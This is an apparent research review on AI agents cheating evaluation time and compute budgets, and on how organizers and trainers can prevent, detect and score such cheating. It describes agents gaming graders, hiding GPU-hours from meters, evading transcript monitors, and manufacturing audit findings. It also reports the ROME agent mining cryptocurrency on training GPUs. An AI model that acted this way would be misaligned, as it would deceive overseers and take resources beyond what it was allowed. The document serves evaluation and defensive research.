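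Locking the grader increased median runtime by 25% to 31% for these agents, but by only about 2% for a control that changed nothing. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to extra evaluations and trusted checks. If that time counted against a ten-hour limit, the agent would get only 7.6 to 8 hours of work done. Organizers should pause the clock during such checks, or at least apply them to every agent.

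Instructions are much easier to add than isolation, but they prevent less cheating. BaitBench's rule against shortcuts lowered the average cheating rate only to 54.0%, and its effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%.

In a small early test on other datasets, telling agents to log their experiments eliminated cheating. The main BaitBench runs also told agents to keep a log, but cheating was still common. Because of the early result, Prasad and colleagues also tried a stronger version, asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it. Agents cheated in 40 of 71 runs with this request and 35 of 63 without it, which is 56% either way. Six of the seven agents showed in most of their cheating runs that they had recognized the problem, so lack of awareness doesn't explain the result.

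Clear rules are still worth writing because violations are hard to define without them. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, based on work at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), advises evaluators to state every rule they intend to enforce and no others. When CAISI clarified its own rules, its reviewing software also raised fewer false alarms.

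*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that audits benchmarks for weaknesses before agents can find them. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks, including MLE-bench, and obtained nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task. Patching stopped the original exploits on almost every benchmark, but when BenchJack searched again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four. These four already kept the agent well separated from the grader. Three rounds of patching brought the share below 10% on all four, and to zero on two of them. Building in this separation from the start is therefore much better than relying on later patches.

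Wang and colleagues also published a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions about isolation, the handling of agents' output, AI judges, scoring rules, evaluation logic, permissions and adversarial testing. None is specifically about a timer or a ledger, but some are easy to adapt. For example, Wang and colleagues recommend running an agent that submits nothing and checking that it scores zero. A budget auditor could similarly run a job of known length and check that the meter records it correctly, then try to run one that the meter doesn't record.

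### Detecting violations

Some violations will get past these defenses. To compare ways of finding them, METR inspected unusually high-scoring runs from a set of RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and separately had a language model read the transcripts. Both methods found the same two cases of cheating. The language model alone found two more, and the score check alone found one more.

If the two methods were independent, the estimated total would be about six cases (3 × 4 ÷ 2), one more than the five found. This estimate is very rough because there are so few cases, and it would be too low if both methods tend to miss the same subtle cheating.

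Checking only high scores takes little effort, but it finds only cheating that succeeds. When METR read every o3 run in three affected groups of tasks, it found far more attempts, many of which had failed. Score checks can also miss modest budget gaming, since one hidden hour may add only a point. Looking for unusual amounts of work per recorded hour makes more sense. If a model has trained on twice as many tokens as its GPU could process in the recorded time, the record is wrong regardless of the score.

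Transcripts can reveal failed exploit attempts, but only if the agent leaves evidence in them. Among the exploits Thaman found in models with visible reasoning, 72% came with an explicit rationale, so a monitor that relied on those rationales would miss the other 28%.

NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a more developed monitor. Three language models read each transcript along with a list of known kinds of cheating, examples of what does and doesn't count, and the intended solution. Each gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, and the system flags the run if the average is at least 5. For a budget audit, the reviewers would also need the ledger and a list of permitted models and keys. Otherwise they might miss a forbidden request that looks ordinary.

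### How to score a flagged run

Once the organizers have confirmed a violation, they can give the run zero, give it the baseline score or exclude it. Suppose an agent does 20 runs. Fifteen are honest and average 40 points. The other five use hidden compute and average 80, but would have averaged 20 without it, because the agent cheats when a task is too hard for it. Its honest average would be 35. If the baseline score is 10, the alternatives give:

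| Treatment of the five runs | Average over all runs counted |
|---|---|
| Accept the reported scores | 50 |
| Exclude them | 40 |
| Give the baseline score | 32.5 |
| Give zero | 30 |

Excluding the runs in which this agent cheated makes it look better than it is, because most of those runs were on hard tasks. Scoring them as zero or at the baseline makes it look worse than it is, because it could have earned some points without cheating. If it had cheated mostly on easy tasks, excluding those runs would also make it look worse than it is.

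How an evaluation scores runs that cheat can greatly change its result. METR (2026) estimated the length of software task, measured by how long people take, at which GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure, 71 hours when those runs were discarded, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. Discarding them left no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

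A scoring rule can also exclude timed-out runs without anyone intending it to. Pinchuk reports the median of the first five successful runs, so a timeout lowers an agent's success rate but not its main score. An agent can therefore start one last long training job, benefit if it finishes, and lose nothing on the main score if it times out. Readers also need the success rate to see these failures.

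NIST suggests discarding runs with violations when they are rare and automatically marking them as failures when they are common. Discarding them is reasonable when the score is an average over many runs, because one missing run changes little. But when each task has only one or two runs, excluding even one run can remove the hardest task.

A score of zero is probably the best default for a confirmed violation. It discourages cheating more than assigning the baseline score does, and agents can't improve their average by cheating on tasks they expect to fail. If the organizers' meter was faulty, they should repeat the affected runs. If many agents used the same loophole, the organizers should close it and rerun every agent, because repeating only the flagged runs would give those agents a second chance.

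Whether an agent meant to exceed its budget matters less for its score than for judging the agent. NIST's *Background* defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, regardless of what the model understood. An accidental overrun can invalidate a comparison as much as a deliberate one, and leaving either uncorrected puts models that stayed within the limit at a disadvantage.

### Checking a published score

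Many of these details are missing from published results. CAISI learned that it had been running SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, with internet access while others ran it without only by reading transcripts that they had posted. Before relying on a score, a reader should look for answers to these questions:

- What exactly did the budget count, and on what hardware?
- Did the total include the agent's own model, sub-agents and calls to outside models?
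- Could the agent write to the timer, the ledger or the grader, or find an access key it didn't need?
- What happened to runs that reached the limit?
- Did anyone rerun the submission on a clean machine and compare the ledger with the provider's bill?
- How did the organizers look for violations, and did they look for budget gaming in particular?
- How many runs did they flag, and what would the score be if they had treated those runs differently?
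- Can outsiders read the transcripts and the itemized ledger?

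## Training agents under time and compute budgets

When developers train an agent on its score, hidden compute that raises the score also changes the agent. This can happen even if the agent hid the compute by accident, because training updates depend on the agent's actions and score, not its intent.

### One update with a hidden hour

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several runs of the same task. Suppose an agent does eight runs under a ten-hour cap, and its scores follow the example curve used earlier. Seven runs stay within the cap and score 34.59 each. In the eighth, the meter fails to count a job, so the agent gets an eleventh hour and scores 35.85.

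The algorithm first subtracts the group's average, 34.75, which leaves +1.10 for the eighth run and −0.16 for each of the others. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, 0.42, to get +2.65 and −0.38. Finally, it adjusts the model to make everything written in the eighth run more likely and everything written in the other seven less likely.

If the honest runs are identical, dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the gain's size, so a hidden hour worth 1.26 points is reinforced as strongly as one worth 12.6. Real runs also vary for other reasons. With a standard deviation of 4.5 points between runs, as for Opus 4.5 on PostTrainBench, a run that gained 1.26 points from a hidden hour would beat a given honest run only about 58% of the time. Many individual updates would then discourage hiding time, but the average update would still encourage it.

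*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calculates how a behavior spreads using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The behavior's average rate changes by Cov(ω, s), where s is 1 for a run that hides compute and 0 otherwise, and ω is the factor by which the update changes that run's probability. Suppose one run in eight hides compute, and the update multiplies the probability of such runs by 1.30 and of honest runs by 0.96. The rate then rises from 12.5% to 16.2%. With the same step size each time, more than half of the runs would hide compute after nine updates.

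If no run hides compute, the covariance between hiding and score is zero and training can't reinforce hiding, so a single accidental discovery can matter a lot. Training can also reinforce hiding that only coincides with a high score and doesn't cause it. Similarly, if an agent's best runs happen to be the ones in which it inspected the meter, training will make it inspect the meter more often.

### Whether the habit spreads to other tasks

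An agent that learns to hide GPU-hours on one task might learn only that trick, or it might become more willing to exploit flaws elsewhere. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want. In one, the model records sales on the last day of the quarter and can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale, which is much like falsifying a record of compute use.

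All four open models tested exploited the settings more often after training for reasoning, which included reinforcement learning on math and coding problems. The relative increases ranged from 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

The increase in cheating outside coding suggests that the habit can spread, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't tell how much came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from a general change in how the models reason. Greater ability explains part of the increase, because some earlier models struggled to get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. None of the settings tested a limit on compute.

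Højmark and colleagues have more direct evidence that learning to cheat generalizes. Besides the versions of o3 described earlier, they tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and a copy that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Invented documents about the grader's preferences shifted the original model's behavior towards those preferences by an average of 33 percentage points, and shifted the copy's behavior by an average of 86 points.

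In another experiment, o3 had a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version from the training run broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents implied that the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% of the time when they implied that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. If the same holds for budgets, the later version would mostly stay within a cap when it thought the grader rewarded doing so, and often exceed it when it thought the grader rewarded only results.

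The effect may depend on the model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Olmo 3 also had the smallest increase in the specification-gaming study, possibly because its starting version had already been trained on the written reasoning of two models trained with reinforcement learning. In the tests by Alparslan and colleagues, Olmo 3 was the model whose instrumental reasoning fell overall.

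### ROME and the diverted GPUs

One agent diverted compute during training. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how teams at Alibaba trained ROME, an open model that writes code and uses tools. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The developers first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. But the violations recurred across several runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent itself had started mining cryptocurrency on GPUs meant for training and, in one case, had opened a remote connection to an outside address.

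The developers called these events "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning with tools. They also reported that the events were neither requested in the tasks nor needed to complete them, which makes "instrumental" a doubtful label. Mining would help with a coding task only if the agent could spend the proceeds on something that raised its score, and the developers described no way for it to do so.

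A behavior that doesn't affect the score can persist because its covariance with reward is close to zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. The agent may have learned the commands from its earlier training data or found them in files it was working on. The developers don't report how many episodes there were or how many GPU-hours were lost.

ROME is therefore weak evidence about caps. The agent took compute, but there is no sign that a limit lowered its score or that mining helped it get around one. A cap on GPU-hours would have limited how much compute it could take, but an agent under a cap can still mine with hours its task doesn't need without hurting its score. A penalty per GPU-hour would have discouraged mining if the meter had counted the hours spent on it. ROME is better evidence for monitoring agents from outside, since the developers' first warning came from the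 firewall, not their training curves. They later built training tasks with planted security hazards, along with examples of safe behavior.

### Patching a leak or penalizing its use

Developers who find a leak can close it, or leave it open and penalize runs they catch using it. If they close it, no run in the example gets an eleventh hour, so all eight score the same and training doesn't reinforce hiding the leak's use. An agent that keeps trying to use the closed leak wastes a little time, which slightly lowers its score.

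A penalty is less reliable. Under the earlier detection formula, a score of zero deters one hidden hour if developers catch at least 3.5% of cases. This also holds in training if the updates use raw differences between scores. But GRPO divides those differences by the group's standard deviation, which a zero makes much larger. In the group of eight, a detected run gets −2.65 and an undetected one gets +2.65, so developers would have to catch half of all cases. If honest runs instead varied with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, developers would have to catch about 10%.

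Penalties can also push an agent towards methods that are harder to detect. Suppose it has two ways to hide an hour of compute, and developers catch the first 50% of the time and the second 1% of the time. With raw scores, the first method earns 17.9 points on average and the second 35.5, compared with 34.6 for an honest run. Training would make the first method less common and the second more common, so developers would see fewer violations while the agent hid more compute.

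Even an effective penalty may not change the agent's goals. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behavior may only update a model's beliefs about what each setting rewards. An agent penalized for hiding GPU-hours might learn that this developer checks GPU usage records, and still use a stray access key in another setting.

Patching one exploit doesn't remove the agent's learned habit of gaming the score, so developers sometimes have to replace the whole scoring rule. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to find hidden behaviors they had planted in other models. Their first two rules scored each investigation separately, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. A rule that compared two investigations of the same target was more resistant to gaming.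 Rosu and Wang also had to include targets with no hidden behaviors to keep false alarms low.

Another approach is inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the exploit is allowed, so that using it doesn't teach the model to break rules. Højmark and colleagues say this is a partial remedy and that models trained this way can still generalize badly.

If an agent can use compute that its budget doesn't count, the safest response is probably to patch the leak and restart training from a checkpoint saved before exploiting it raised the agent's reward. Developers can keep running the detector for this exploit without feeding its results into the reward. Training then doesn't push the agent to evade the detector, and developers can use it to check whether the patch worked.

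### Timely Machine

In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, to finish within a stated time. Earlier work mostly controlled the length of a model's answers, which is a poor measure of time when the model has to wait for tools.

They first tested how much such waiting matters by having six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, play four text adventure games on the same hardware. In one game, with no added delay and 50 to 120 seconds to play, the 8B model beat the 14B and 32B models because it could make more moves. When each action took about 50 seconds, all the models made a similar number of moves and the 32B model did best in every game.

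Ma and colleagues trained the model in two stages. They first used examples, including a million solutions that a larger model had written with access to a timer. They then used a variant of GRPO with eight attempts at each task. The model could query a timer, which ran as a separate service, to check how long it had been working. To imitate faster and slower machines, the timer multiplied the real time by a varying factor and added noise.

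On math and science questions, a late answer earned nothing and a wrong answer on time earned 0.1. A correct answer on time earned

R = 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.4 × sin(πt/2T),

where t is the time used and T is the limit. This comes to 0.66 after a tenth of the time, 0.88 after half and 1.0 at the limit. The curve flattens near the limit, so the model gains little by cutting it close.

This reward encourages an agent to use its time, whether or not the time helps. An agent that finds the answer immediately could earn almost 0.4 more by waiting. Some of Astra's runs in AgentTime similarly slept until the deadline. Ma and colleagues do not report such waiting. In one published example, the trained model solved a problem in 1.36 of the 5.31 seconds allowed and stopped, although waiting would have earned it about 0.24 more under the training reward.

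For the time-limited tests, each model was first timed without a limit, then allowed 0.75, 1, 2 or 3 times as long, with late answers counted as wrong. Training raised average accuracy across these limits from 71.2% to 78.0% on MATH (a set of competition problems), from 40.0% to 42.5% on AIME, and from 37.5% to 49.5% on GPQA.

The gains were larger on four Kaggle tasks, where average accuracy rose from 33% to 82%. The trained model beat GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on all four. It also improved greatly on the four text games. Practice on the same tasks may explain much of these gains, because all four games were in the training set and the Kaggle tasks seem to have been too.

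The table shows how often the model finished on time when it had only 0.75 times as long as it would normally take.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | AIME | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| After learning from examples | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Examples, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| Examples, then the time-based reward | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

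Most of the improvement came from the examples. The time-based reward added about two more correct answers out of 30 on AIME, four percentage points on GPQA and nothing on MATH. Reinforcement learning without a time limit undid much of what the examples had taught. Developers who want an agent to keep to deadlines may therefore need to include deadlines throughout its training.

### Charging for compute in the reward

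A reward can also subtract points for tokens, hours or dollars, as the reward-rate method of Tian and Yang does for time. This gives the agent a reason to skip checks. At the earlier rate of 1.31 points per hour, a half-hour check reduces the reward by 0.66 points. If a faulty submission scores zero instead of 34.6, the check raises the average reward only if it catches a fault in more than 1.9% of runs.

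Some checks catch faults that the grader doesn't detect, such as an overlap between the training data and the test. These checks never raise the score, so a penalty for each unit of time or compute discourages them in every run. A cap discourages them only when the agent might run out, because an agent with time to spare loses nothing by checking its work.

Developers could exclude the time spent on checks from the budget, but an agent could then do other work in uncounted time by labeling it as a check. A safer option is to have the grader test for the faults that the checks are meant to catch.

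Short deadlines can also discourage checks, even without a penalty for using time or compute. Timely Machine instructed models to avoid cross-validation on its Kaggle tasks, a standard way to test a model on data it wasn't trained on. Given 5.32 seconds to classify plant species, the trained model built one quick classifier and submitted it after 5.22 seconds without validating it. That was reasonable with so little time, but an agent trained mostly on such tasks might also skip validation on a ten-hour job.

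### Varying the budget between episodes

Training with many time limits can teach an agent to adapt. Ma and colleagues found that their model reasoned for longer when it had more time, while the ordinary Qwen models barely changed. Their model also checked the timer on every question in the reduced-time tests. Late answers earned nothing, and the reported results give no sign that the model could get around the limit, so this behavior isn't evidence of restraint.

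Whether an agent trained under varied budgets learns to probe its limits probably depends more on how reliably developers enforce the budgets than on how much the budgets vary. On the example curve, an agent that spends three minutes of its ten hours testing whether the meter misses anything lowers its score by 0.07 points. If a leak would allow one extra hour, the test raises the agent's expected score when more than about 5% of the training environments leak. If a leak would allow 100 extra hours, that threshold falls to one environment in 500. The agent can't tell in advance which environments leak, so it would learn to probe them all.

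A wider variety of environments could strengthen such a habit. If developers spread 1,000 updates evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be rewarded in ten updates, while a strategy that works everywhere can be rewarded in all 1,000. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework that developers could use to test this by measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

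The toy model in *Physics of RL* links more varied training to reward-seeking. It also suggests that a low starting rate of reward-seeking gives limited protection, because enough variety can still make reward-seeking dominate. But a reader of the paper commented that arithmetic also works across many environments and isn't reward-seeking. Variety should also help honest general skills, such as checking how much time is left. If no environment leaks, probing the meter only wastes time, and more variety gives training more chances to discourage it.

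Good behavior learned through reinforcement learning can also generalize. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training didn't cover. Developers may therefore be able to train agents to respect compute limits. But an agent that respects limits can behave identically in training to one that only expects the grader to check them.

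Developers could test the effect of varied budgets by training one copy of a model with a fixed compute budget and another with varied budgets, enforcing both strictly. They could then give both copies a new task in which the meter fails to count some of the compute used and there is no sign that anyone is checking. If the copy trained with varied budgets used uncounted compute more often, that training would have taught it to probe its limits. If it did so less often, that would be some evidence of restraint, provided that it had noticed the flaw and could have gained from the extra compute.
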